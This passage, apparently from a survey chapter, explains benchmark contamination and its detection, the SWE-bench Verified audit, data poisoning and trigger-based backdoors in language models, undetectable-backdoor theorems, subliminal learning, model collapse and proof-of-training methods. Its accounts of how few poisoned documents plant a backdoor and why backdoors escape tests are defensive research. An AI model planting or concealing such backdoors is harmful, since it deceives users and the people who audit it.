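Some of the revised questions already had correct answers. Ten of the review's 19 categories of fault concern the worked solution, and others concern notation. But many of the corrections affected scores. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the new version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or official answer had been wrong.

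Those gains are consistent with better questions, but they don't prove that every correction was right. The reviewers had seen the models' answers, and if they sometimes accepted a mistake that several models shared, scores would also rise. Zhai and colleagues limited this risk by having two expert teams independently propose each repair and leaving the final decision to people.

The team kept the 689 uncertain questions and noted what made each one uncertain and what kind of expert might resolve it. Some depend on unstated assumptions or need specialist knowledge that the team didn't have. Experts had looked at others and still disagreed about the answers.

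## Contamination: when the test was in the training data

Even a benchmark whose answers are all correct can overstate a model's ability if the training data included its test questions or close variants of them. This is called contamination. It easily happens by accident, because people post benchmarks on the web and developers train on web text. It is hard to rule out even with access to the whole training corpus, because a question can reappear in different words.

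### Degrees of contamination

Suppose a benchmark contains this question:

"A baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 70 rolls before noon. How many rolls are left?"

The answer is 26. The training corpus might contain any of these relatives.

| Degree | Text in the corpus | What the model could carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | The same 20 words, perhaps followed by "26" | The answer |
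| Paraphrase or translation | "Twelve trays hold eight rolls apiece. If a baker has sold 70 by midday, how many remain?" | The answer, if the model connects the two wordings |
| Same problem, other numbers | "A florist fills 9 buckets with 15 roses each and sells 80 roses. How many are left?" | The method |
| Same source | Other exercises from the same textbook | Vocabulary, style and typical tricks |

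*DCR* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar scale and compares its levels to what a student might learn before an exam: the questions in other words, the chapter covered, the questions themselves, or the questions with the answers. The researchers trained nine models further on different kinds of contaminated text. The smallest had 500 million parameters. Its accuracy on SST-2, which asks whether a piece of text is positive or negative, rose from 29% to 38% with text on related subjects, to 42% with text about the benchmark, and to about 92% with the test items, whether or not the answers were included.

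Training on related text hardly improved the same model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Training on the test items raised its score from 5% to 12% without the answers and to 10% with them. The large gain on SST-2 may also be partly due to format. Guessing between two options gives about 50%, so a model that scores 29% probably often fails to give a usable answer.

### What contamination does to a score

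People use a benchmark score to estimate how often a model will be right about questions it has not met before. Suppose a model answers 60% of new questions correctly, has seen 30% of the benchmark, and always recalls the answers it has seen. Its expected score is

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72.

Suppose a model scores 72% on a benchmark, but 30% of the questions leaked into its training data and it answers all of those correctly. Its accuracy on new questions is then 60%, so a user who expects 28 errors in 100 new questions will get about 40. In general, if s is the score and c is the share of questions that leaked, the model's accuracy on new questions is (s − c)/(1 − c). Users of a commercial model can't apply this correction because they rarely know c. A longer benchmark doesn't help if the same share of it has leaked.

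### Searching the corpus

Anyone who has the corpus can search it for test items. The usual method compares n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, often with n = 13. The baker question has 20 words, so it and any verbatim copy contain 20 − 13 + 1 = 8 different 13-grams. The first runs from "A" to the second "rolls", the next from "baker" to "before", and so on. A filter removes a training document if it contains any of these, or more than a fixed share of them.

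Replacing "and" with "then" keeps the question's meaning, but the filter no longer finds a match, because "and" is the tenth word and all eight 13-grams include it. Changing "70" to "60" also prevents a match, because "70" is the twelfth word and is in all eight too. Shorter n-grams would catch both altered versions, but they would also flag many uncontaminated documents that only share an ordinary phrase.

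An embedding search ranks the texts in a corpus by how similar they are in meaning to a test item. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A person or a language model then has to read the closest matches, because two texts on the same subject may pose different problems.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched Olmo 3's public training corpus, covering a 1% random sample of the text from the first training stages and all the data from later stages, about 260 gigabytes in total. They looked for semantic duplicates, meaning training examples that pose the same task as a test item, pose a more general one, or supply the key idea. For example, one item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, asks for a function that turns a list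 of lists into a single list. The corpus contained a function that does the same job with different variable names and a different method. They call training on such material soft contamination.

Every MBPP exercise had at least one semantic duplicate among its closest matches, as did 76% of a set of competition problems from the website CodeForces. Standard filters would have missed nearly all of these duplicates. A 13-gram filter would have removed 6.1% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.1% of the MBPP duplicates. All the filters that Spiesberger and colleagues tried would together have removed 10.9% and 0.6%, respectively.

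These counts depend on the language model that judged the matches. In a hand-labeled sample of pairs, the judge had wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates. At that rate, a problem with a hundred unrelated matches would have a 99.7% chance of seeming to have a duplicate when it had none. But a stronger model rechecked the flagged pairs, and 24% of the CodeForces problems ended up with no duplicate, which would be very unlikely if false alarms were that common. The judge also missed up to 30% of one type of duplicate, which would make the counts too low.

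If a 13-gram search finds nothing, the searched text contains no verbatim copies, but it may contain any number of paraphrases, or even copies with a single word changed. A negative result from an embedding search is stronger evidence, but how strong depends on how many matches someone reads and how much of the corpus was searched. The closest match was a duplicate for only 28% of the CodeForces problems. Spiesberger and colleagues found no duplicates of MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories, but they had searched only 1% of the text from the first training stages.

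At least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, even though the developers had tried to remove test items. The Olmo team has since corrected the mistake.

### Membership inference

Most developers keep their training corpus secret, so outsiders have to estimate from the model's behaviour whether a given text was in the corpus. This is called membership inference. The simplest method runs the text through the model and classifies it as seen if the average probability the model assigns to its tokens is high enough. Common phrases get high probabilities even when the model has never seen the whole text, so a method called Zlib also takes into account how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text.

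Researchers usually report AUC, the probability that a detection method scores a randomly chosen text from the training data higher than a randomly chosen text the model has not seen. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods on the Olmo 2 models, whose training data is public. The best methods, including Zlib, one of the oldest and simplest, reached 0.68. No method that learned from labeled examples did better.

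The results were much better for some material relevant to testing. The more effective methods averaged 0.88 on GSM8K problems and 0.90 on worked solutions to them, compared with 0.57 on ordinary web pages about mathematics. So an auditor may be more likely to detect leaked exercises than a leaked news article.

### The missing comparison

An auditor who accuses a developer of training on a test needs to know the false-positive rate of the detection method, which is the share of unseen texts that it wrongly flags. Measuring this requires texts that the model has certainly not seen but that otherwise resemble the suspect ones. For a closed model, auditors usually choose texts written after its training ended. These mention different people and events, so the method may be detecting a text's age rather than whether the model saw it. Debeshee Das, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr found that classifiers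 that never query the model can beat membership inference on datasets built this way.

*Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026) addresses this objection with a method that needs only the text a model returns. The method shows the model the beginning of a passage, asks for the next word several times, and measures how close the replies are in meaning to the real next word. It repeats this throughout the passage, then does the same with some unseen passages placed in front, which should change the replies more if the model has memorized the text.

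One test of a method for detecting training data compared Wikipedia passages about events of 2015 and 2016 with passages about events of 2025. With the threshold set to flag 5% of the 2025 passages, the method flagged 51% of the older ones for Claude Haiku 4.5, 29% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 21% for GPT-5-Chat. But a model can learn about the events of 2015 from thousands of other pages, so it may predict the words of a passage about them without having seen that passage. The 5% rate applies to passages about 2025, and nobody has measured how often the method flags older passages that were not in the training data.

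Even if we accept the figures, a negative result for GPT-5-Chat is only weak evidence that a text wasn't in the corpus. If an auditor starts with a 50% probability that it was, a negative result lowers that to 45%, because it multiplies the odds by 0.79/0.95, or about 0.83. A positive result multiplies the odds by 0.21/0.05, or 4.2, which raises the probability from 50% to 81%.

Shi and colleagues avoided the problem by matching seen and unseen texts for wording and, where they could, for date and quality. A classifier given only the words, and not the model, then did no better than guessing. When they chose the seen texts at random instead, the AUC of some methods changed by up to 0.42, rising for some and falling for others, so an auditor can't correct results on unmatched texts by subtracting a fixed amount.

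This work shows fairly clearly that the methods are weak on most text, but it doesn't solve the problem for closed models, because matching requires access to the corpus. Anyone building a new benchmark can solve it in advance by writing twice as many questions as they need, publishing a randomly chosen half, and keeping the rest secret. If a model later does much better on the published half, chance is unlikely to explain the gap, and publication is the only systematic difference between the halves.

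### From question order to black-box audits

In 2023, Yonatan Oren and colleagues found another source of randomness, the order of the questions in existing benchmarks. In many benchmark files the order is arbitrary, so a model that wasn't trained on the file should not systematically assign that order a higher probability than others. The auditor calculates the probability the model assigns to the whole file in its published order and in, say, 99 shuffled orders. If the model wasn't trained on the file, the published order has a 1 in 100 chance of being the most probable. The auditor therefore knows the false-positive rate without needing unseen text for comparison.

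The contamination test works only if the model learned the benchmark file in its published order. It can miss paraphrases and single questions scattered across web pages, so a negative result rules out very little. It also requires the model's token probabilities, which major providers increasingly withhold.

*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for contamination that needs only the model's next token. The model continues a document from a chosen point, first without added context and then with extracts from three similar documents placed before it. The extracts tend to help if the document is new to the model, but if the model has memorized it, they help less and often lead the model away from the right token. Only about a tenth of positions give a different result with the extracts, so the method tests 16 promising positions in each document and adds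 up the results over the data set.

On 11 open models, this method had an AUC of 0.95 for telling seen data sets from unseen ones. It detected 89% of the seen data sets at a 5% false-positive rate. Yi and Li's method had an AUC of 0.67 in the same trial. But Lau and colleagues acknowledge that part of their method's success could again come from the difference in date, because the unseen data sets were newer than the models.

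The audit gave no clear result on commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually replied as assistants instead of continuing the document, and produced the right token at only about 1% of positions. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, data sets probably used in training scored much like texts from 2026. MMLU has been public since 2020, yet it scored no higher on any of the five models than the texts chosen as unseen. This is probably because a strong model already predicts most of a familiar text correctly, so the extracts can make little difference. A negative result from such an audit is therefore not evidence that the corpus was clean.

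Placing extra text before a problem can also reverse the results. Shi and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.10 on GSM8K for ReCaLL, an earlier method of this kind, meaning it usually ranked unseen problems as more likely to have been seen than problems the model had seen. The extra problems served as examples of the format and improved the model's predictions on problems it had seen. Yi and Li use a formula similar to ReCaLL's, so their method might fail in the same way on benchmarks with a rigid format.

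### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

If a model can write out the reference solution to a test item, an auditor has more direct evidence of contamination. OpenAI found such evidence for SWE-bench Verified, for years one of the main tests of coding ability. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, took its tasks from fixed bugs in 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the bug report and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works. OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and in 2024 published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

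OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, from February 2026, gives two reasons for dropping the benchmark. One is that models had been exposed to some of its tasks in training. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original programmer's fix for some tasks. The fixes are in public code that many AI developers train on. A bug can usually be fixed in many ways, so a model is unlikely to produce a long fix word for word by chance. The finding doesn't show how many of the 500 tasks each model had seen, or how much that raised its score.

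The other reason is that many of the hidden tests were faulty. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found that at least 59.4% of these tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. Some tests required details of the code that the bug report didn't mention, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

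The audit covered 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because a model often failed them, and found about 82 (59.4%) to be faulty. Three experts had approved every one of those 82 in 2024. Choosing tasks that a model often failed raises the share of faulty ones, as probably happened in Humanity's Last Exam, so 59.4% is not the error rate of the whole benchmark. The faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full 500, but the audit didn't cover the other 362.

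The two faults make each other worse. If a hidden test requires a detail that the bug report leaves out, a model that remembers the original fix can supply it, but a model working only from the report will probably fail. A model with no memory of the fixes could therefore hardly score above 84%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% by the time of the audit, which left little room for improvement through skill alone. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark.

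### Private, new and rewritten tests

Benchmark authors can keep their questions private, which prevents copies from reaching the web. But to test a commercial model, they usually have to send the questions to the developer's servers and trust the developer not to train on them. Outsiders also can't check a private test for wrong answers, which is a serious drawback because they have found many in public tests. Keeping a question private doesn't stop it from resembling a public one, either.

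A question written after a model's training ended can't have been copied into its corpus. Relying on this requires a reliable date for the end of training, which developers don't always publish. A question also loses this advantage once newer models train on later data. Yi and Li could not use a collection with Wikipedia text up to March 2024 on Gemini, because the oldest Gemini model still available had training data up to June 2024. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend benchmarks that authors keep updating, or that draw questions at random from a growing pool. New questions can still be old problems in a different form, especially in school mathematics or routine programming.

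Testers can also rewrite existing items. If the baker sells 60 rolls instead of 70, the answer becomes 36, and a model that still answers 26 is probably recalling the original. A lower overall score on the rewritten items suggests that the model relied on memory, provided the new versions are no harder. If the score stays the same, the model probably wasn't reciting answers, but soft contamination could still have helped it, because training on questions similar to the original also prepares it for the rewritten version.

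Developers now produce variants of test questions in bulk, mostly without meaning to. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, describe a training set of 486 billion tokens that a language model made by rephrasing web pages. They tested formats including tutorials, question-and-answer lists, and mathematics problems with worked solutions. If an original page contained a test question, the rephrased page might contain a version that a 13-gram filter would miss.

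### Practice or recall

One objection is that soft contamination is ordinary learning, much as students prepare for exams by solving similar problems without cheating, and that developers do well to train on every common type of task. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that this is a fair objection, but reply that developers should then say openly that the test is no longer separate from the training data, and that even very good performance on familiar types of problem may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

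To test how far an improvement carries over, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on versions of half of a test, then measured its accuracy on that half, on the other half, and on a different test of a similar skill. Recall alone would raise accuracy only on the first half. If accuracy also rises on the other half, the model has learned something about that kind of question, and if it rises on the different test too, the model has learned something broader. For MuSR, the different test was TrueDetective, a set of detective puzzles. For MBPP, it was HumanEval, another set of Python exercises. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

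| Added training material | Half used in training | Other half | Different test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| MuSR, regenerated versions | +19.8 | +20.2 | +1.0 |
| MBPP, exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

Training on exact copies of MBPP exercises mostly produced recall. Training on semantic duplicates of the same exercises improved all three results, which looks like ordinary learning. On MuSR, the model got better at MuSR questions, including ones it had not seen, but not at the detective puzzles in TrueDetective. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization. The evidence for it is weaker than the table suggests, because TrueDetective may have been too hard to show an improvement. Olmo 3 scored only 28% on it, and guessing gives about 24%.

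Similarity of subject alone doesn't explain the gains. When the researchers used the non-duplicate corpus texts most similar to MuSR questions, accuracy rose by less than 3 points. On ZebraLogic, however, semantic duplicates barely helped, and one way of rewriting the puzzles lowered the score by more than 8 points.

The researchers also tested a more realistic level of contamination. They put four rewritten versions of each of 125 MuSR questions into a set of 10,000 training examples, a rate they had estimated from the duplicates of MBPP. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other MuSR questions than they did after training on clean data. The evidence was weaker for Olmo 3 than for the two Qwen models. Olmo 3 showed no such gap after five passes, and part of its later gap arose because the model trained on clean data got worse.

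A model's benchmark score can rise even without training on versions of the questions. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) selected sets of web pages whose word frequencies matched those of seven benchmarks to varying degrees, then trained new models on the same amount of text from each set. The closer the match, the higher the models scored on those seven benchmarks. Their average score on four other benchmarks showed no such trend.

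Whether practice makes a score misleading therefore depends on what someone wants to predict from it. A model that practised on MuSR answers about 86% of new MuSR questions correctly, so a user with questions of that type can rely on the figure. A user whose problems are unfamiliar to the model needs results from a second test of the same skill that the developer did not train for. Spiesberger and colleagues advise choosing a test on which the model already does well above chance, so that a lack of improvement is informative.

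## Planted data, machine-written data and proof of origin

Test questions mostly get into training data by accident. But some people deliberately put text where developers will collect it, to change how a model behaves. Researchers call this poisoning. Language models also write a growing share of the text on the web, and training on their output can change a new model in ways that nobody could predict by reading that output. Better records of where data came from would help with both problems, though a statement with a known origin can still be false.

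### When someone chooses the errors

An average error rate is much less useful for judging a user's own risk when someone chose where to put the errors than when they are random slips. If only five pages in ten billion mention the invented drug, a person who wants the model to give a dangerous dose has to change only those five, which raises the share of pages with errors by 0.00000005 percentage points.

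Poisoning can also give a model a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so it still does well on ordinary benchmarks.

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%. Large corpora would then be fairly safe, because an attacker would have to poison ten million documents in a corpus of ten billion. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch on text containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. These documents were meant to make the models write gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text otherwise, a harmless backdoor.

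With 250 documents, the backdoor worked at all four model sizes, even though the documents made up a much smaller share of the larger corpora.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in the 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

With 100 poisoned documents, the attack didn't work reliably at any model size. Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and twice as much text, and the number of poisoned documents again mattered much more than their share of the training text. They found the same pattern for a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German, and for one added during later training on example answers.

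The largest of these models is small by current standards. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which earlier research found harder to plant. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

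Later work suggests that this training can remove much of the effect of at least one kind of poisoning. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studied text meant to make models prefer one of two named things. When this text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, it raised the preference of a 65-million-parameter model by 18.6 percentage points. Training on example answers then cut the increase to 7.4 points, about 40% of the effect. Models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15% of the effect. A general preference shows up in ordinary conversation, where later training can correct it, but a backdoor might survive better because ordinary examples don't contain its trigger.

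Poisoning affects a model's average quality differently. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the training tokens and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage approximately followed

Δ ≈ C ε<sup>a</sup>,

where C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. If a were 2, for example, a tenth as much poison would do a hundredth of the damage. If the formula also holds at very low rates, 250 documents in a large corpus would have almost no effect on average quality. A developer who monitored only that average could easily miss a working backdoor.

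### The chance of finding 250 documents

Suppose 250 documents in a corpus of ten billion are poisoned, and reviewers read a random sample of one million. Each poisoned document has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being in the sample, so the probability that the sample contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)<sup>250</sup> ≈ 2.5%.

At five minutes per document, the review would take more than 40 working years. If the reviewers found nothing wrong, the 3/n rule would still allow for 30,000 bad documents, 120 times the actual number. They would have to read about 119 million documents to have a 95% chance of including even one that was poisoned.

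They would also have to recognise it, and a fluent page with a false claim doesn't stand out the way a page of gibberish does. The automated judge described earlier wrongly flags 5% of clean documents, so any poisoned documents it flagged would be mixed in with 500 million false alarms.

Anthropic nevertheless argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to act first. The developer can inspect the data and the trained model afterwards, and can search the whole corpus for a suspicious phrase once someone reports it. Until then, the developer has to guess which phrase the attacker chose.

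### Medical misinformation

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), published in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues simulated an attack on The Pile, a widely used public training corpus, by replacing some of its text with medical misinformation. According to NYU Langone, a New York medical centre involved in the research, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so a hospital could not have detected the poisoning from those scores.

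The researchers therefore proposed checking a model's answers instead of its corpus. Their method compares medical claims in an answer with a knowledge graph, a database of known relationships such as which drug treats which disease. It caught about 92% of the harmful content in their tests. The method works without finding the poisoned documents, but it relies on the graph, which may be out of date or have no entry for a new drug.

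### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also learn something unwanted from data that contains no false statements. Developers often train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from output that seems unrelated to those traits, an effect they called subliminal learning.

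*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical experiment. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything else and train a student model on 10,000 of the remaining examples. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then answers "cat" more often than before, even though fact-checking every training example would find no errors.

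A toy example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model has only two internal numbers, v and w. Its preference for cats is v + w, and the digits it writes depend only on v. The teacher and student both start with v = 1 and w = 1, so each has a preference of 2. Training the teacher to prefer cats raises both of its numbers to 2. Training the student to write the same digits as the teacher then raises the student's v to 2, which raises its preference for cats from 2 to 3. A student that started with v = 5 would have to lower v to match the teacher's digits, so its preference for cats would fall.

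Cloud and colleagues proved the general result that, if a student starts from the same internal numbers as the teacher, a small enough training step towards the teacher's output cannot move it away from the teacher's trait. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that this argument assumes a single step, but real training takes many. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, traits generally did not pass between models with different starting points.

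Newer experiments suggest that a shared starting point helps a great deal but is not necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) compared students trained on a biased teacher's numbers with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. When teacher and student started as the same small model, 97% of the students had a stronger preference for the chosen animal than any control. The median gain among those students was 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both their initial weights and the order of their earlier training text, only 19% of students beat every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points. A few gained much more, one of them 61 points.

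Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they adjusted all of a student's parameters instead of using LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small add-on to the model. It also depended on the instructions placed before the question. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the instructions used in training, but in only 13% without them. Tang and colleagues did find transfer after adjusting all the parameters, but they used a different and much smaller model.

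Even if subliminal learning is fragile, checking the content of training data is not always enough. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that filtering by meaning may not control which traits a student model inherits. A record of which model wrote each document would help, because developers could see when a teacher and student had a common ancestor.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

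If people can't find the fault in the data, they might look for it in the trained model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that this can fail too. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company can build in a backdoor that lets it slightly alter any application to change the decision on it.

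Let h be an honestly trained classifier and h′ one with a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test T,

|Pr[T flags h′] − Pr[T flags h]|

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n as a security setting n grows. In practice, a test would flag clean and backdoored classifiers equally often. Goldwasser and colleagues proved two versions of the theorem:

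- For any classifier, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor that is undetectable to someone who can only submit inputs and see the answers. Such a tester cannot feasibly find even one input on which the two versions differ.
- For two particular training methods, which produce fairly simple models, the backdoor is undetectable even to someone who has the training data and every internal number of the model.

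Both versions depend on cryptographic assumptions that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution. Most cryptographers believe these assumptions, but nobody has proved them. A search with unlimited computing time could still find the backdoor, whereas the limit set by Rice's theorem applies however long a program runs.

The theorem applies to a dishonest trainer, not to someone who only adds documents to a corpus. Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoning the data would probably leave detectable traces. The stronger version of the theorem also doesn't cover the large networks behind language models. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' experiments, or all planted behaviours, are undetectable.

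*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on what poisoning can hide when the attacker influences training only through labels that mark whether each example contains the trigger. If, for example, 500 labeled examples are enough for training to install the rule for what counts as a trigger, a defender with 500 similar labeled examples can run the same training and get a model that follows approximately the same rule. This kind of poisoning cannot install a rule that no efficient method could learn from examples.

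This doesn't give the defender a way to discover a backdoor, because it requires a representative set of labeled triggers, which someone who doesn't suspect a backdoor won't have. Kaneko's result also doesn't contradict the earlier theorem, because in the stronger version the dishonest company tampers with the random choices made during training.

Sometimes a defender can remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands without knowing whether there are germs on them. Their example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To calculate x + y, the defender chooses a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. The u cancels out. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so repeating this with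 different values of u and taking the most common result almost always gives the right sum. An attacker who corrupted the answer for one particular x and y would gain nothing, because the defender almost never asks the program to add those two numbers.

The method works because the structure of addition lets us replace one question with several random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for tasks whose true answers are close to certain simple mathematical functions. Nobody knows how to replace a question about a patient's medicine with random questions in this way.

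### Text written by machines

Subliminal learning can happen in one round of training. Another concern arises when models repeatedly train on text written by earlier models. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that such models get worse with each generation. They called this decline model collapse. Rare material disappears first. In one of their examples, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits by the ninth generation.

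Repeated sampling shows why rare material is vulnerable. Suppose one document in a corpus of N contains a warning about kidney disease, and a developer makes a new corpus by drawing N documents at random from the old one, with repeats allowed. The warning is lost with probability

(1 − 1/N)<sup>N</sup> ≈ 37%.

Once a document is lost from a corpus, no later corpus drawn from that one can contain it. A language model also learns from a finite sample and can miss what is rare, although it does more than copy documents.

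Critics replied that developers don't usually throw away their old data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) compared what happens when each generation's new data replaces the old data and when it is added to it. In a simple mathematical model, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulates, the error never exceeds about 1.64 (π²/6) times its first-generation value. In their experiments with language models, keeping the original data also prevented collapse. But a developer who collects fresh text from the web has to know which of it people wrote, and mixing in old text doesn't correct errors in the new text.

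Another option is to check machine-written data before training on it. Yunzhen Feng and colleagues (2024) found that even an imperfect verifier can prevent model collapse by selecting the better examples. This works well for formal proofs, where Lean can reject invalid ones. For the drug dose, the verifier would again need a reliable source for the correct limit.

Estimates of how much of the web is machine-written depend on what people count. In 2025, the marketing firm Graphite estimated that machines had mostly written about half of newly published English-language articles. Ahrefs, which makes tools for search marketing, found at least some machine-written text on 74% of the new pages it examined that April. Both relied on automatic detectors, which make mistakes, and looked only at new pages. Neither figure measures the share of machine-written text in a training corpus, since developers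 filter out many pages and sometimes add machine-written text on purpose, as Niklaus and colleagues did.

### Signed records

Provenance records can list who wrote a document, which model helped, and what a developer later did to it. Cryptography can make these records hard to forge. A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. If a developer publishes the hash of a corpus before training, an auditor can later check whether even one letter has changed. A digital signature also shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved that exact file.

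Suppose the manufacturer of the invented drug signs its official page. If someone changes the limit on a copy from 0.5 milligrams per kilogram to 5, the signature no longer matches and the developer can reject the copy. But if the manufacturer made the same error before signing, the signature is valid even though the limit is wrong. A signature also can't prove that a person wrote the text, since people can sign what a model wrote.

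A signature on a document doesn't show that a developer trained a model on it. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) observed that developers typically made general claims about their training data that nobody could verify. A developer might list a licensed library and leave out a private collection it also used.

### Proving which data trained a model

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) use the term Proof-of-Training-Data for a method that lets a developer convince a verifier that a stated body of data produced a particular model.

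One approach is to repeat parts of the training. The developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different stages, and records which data it used between them. The verifier starts from one checkpoint, trains on the stated data, and checks whether the result is close enough to the next checkpoint. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would manage training data, points out that verifying every interval requires repeating the whole training run.

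Repeating only a random sample of intervals takes less compute, but a verifier who repeats 20 out of 1,000 has only a 2% chance of catching undeclared data that appears in just one interval. The verifier must also allow for small differences in the results, because large training runs rarely repeat exactly on different hardware. A few extra documents might change the results too little to be detected.

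Choi and colleagues add two checks. The first relies on a model temporarily doing better on data it has just seen. If the developer claims to have used certain documents just before a checkpoint, the verifier can test for this improvement without repeating the training. This is related to membership inference, but the verifier has the checkpoints and the developer's own account of the order. The second check makes the developer commit in advance to a random seed, the starting value from which a computer generates all the random choices in training, so that a dishonest developer can't try many seeds and keep the one that suits them. They report that their methods caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat, including all the known attacks on earlier checks of this kind.

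Developers may not want to show a verifier their data or checkpoints. A zero-knowledge proof would let them prove that they carried out the training correctly without revealing either. The verifier would need the published hash of the corpus and a short proof, and checking the proof would be much quicker than repeating the training.

Producing a proof of training takes far more computation than checking it. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) noted that proving a training run was correct takes considerably more work than the training itself. In 2024, Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues published a system called Kaizen that took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. Checking the proof took 130 milliseconds, however many steps it covered. At 15 minutes per step, proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years on the same equipment. Newer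 systems may be faster, but language models often have thousands of times as many parameters as that classifier.

An efficient proof of training would still have to cover the random choices, because the stronger undetectable backdoor is planted through them while using the stated data and an approved training method. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier could supply the randomness, or that several servers could generate it together if at least one of them is honest. This would prevent the bank's contractor from tampering with the random choices, but not from choosing a bad corpus.

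If 250 poisoned documents and the page with the misprinted limit were in the corpus when the developer published the corpus's hash, a valid proof would confirm that the model was trained on all of them. The proof would still be useful after a patient received the wrong dose, because investigators could search the certified corpus for the drug, find the page, and trace its signature to the manufacturer. But they would need the drug's trial results to learn that the limit should have been 0.5.

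## Why accurate data would still not guarantee true answers

Even if a developer removed every false statement from the training corpus, people would still ask the model questions that the corpus doesn't answer, and true statements about some cases don't settle what is true of others. Several theorems describe the errors that result. They don't prove that language models will always make things up, though people cite some of them as proof of this.

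### Many rules fit the same data

Suppose the corpus correctly reports the safe daily limit of the invented drug for three patients: 30 milligrams at 60 kilograms, 35 at 70 and 40 at 80. One rule that fits is half a milligram per kilogram at any weight. Another is the same rule with a cap of 50 milligrams. For a 120-kilogram patient, the first rule gives 60 milligrams and the second gives 50. Any number of correct reports about patients who weigh 100 kilograms or less would fit both rules. Facts about the cases we have observed don't logically imply anything about other cases, which is the problem of induction that David Hume raised in the 18th century.

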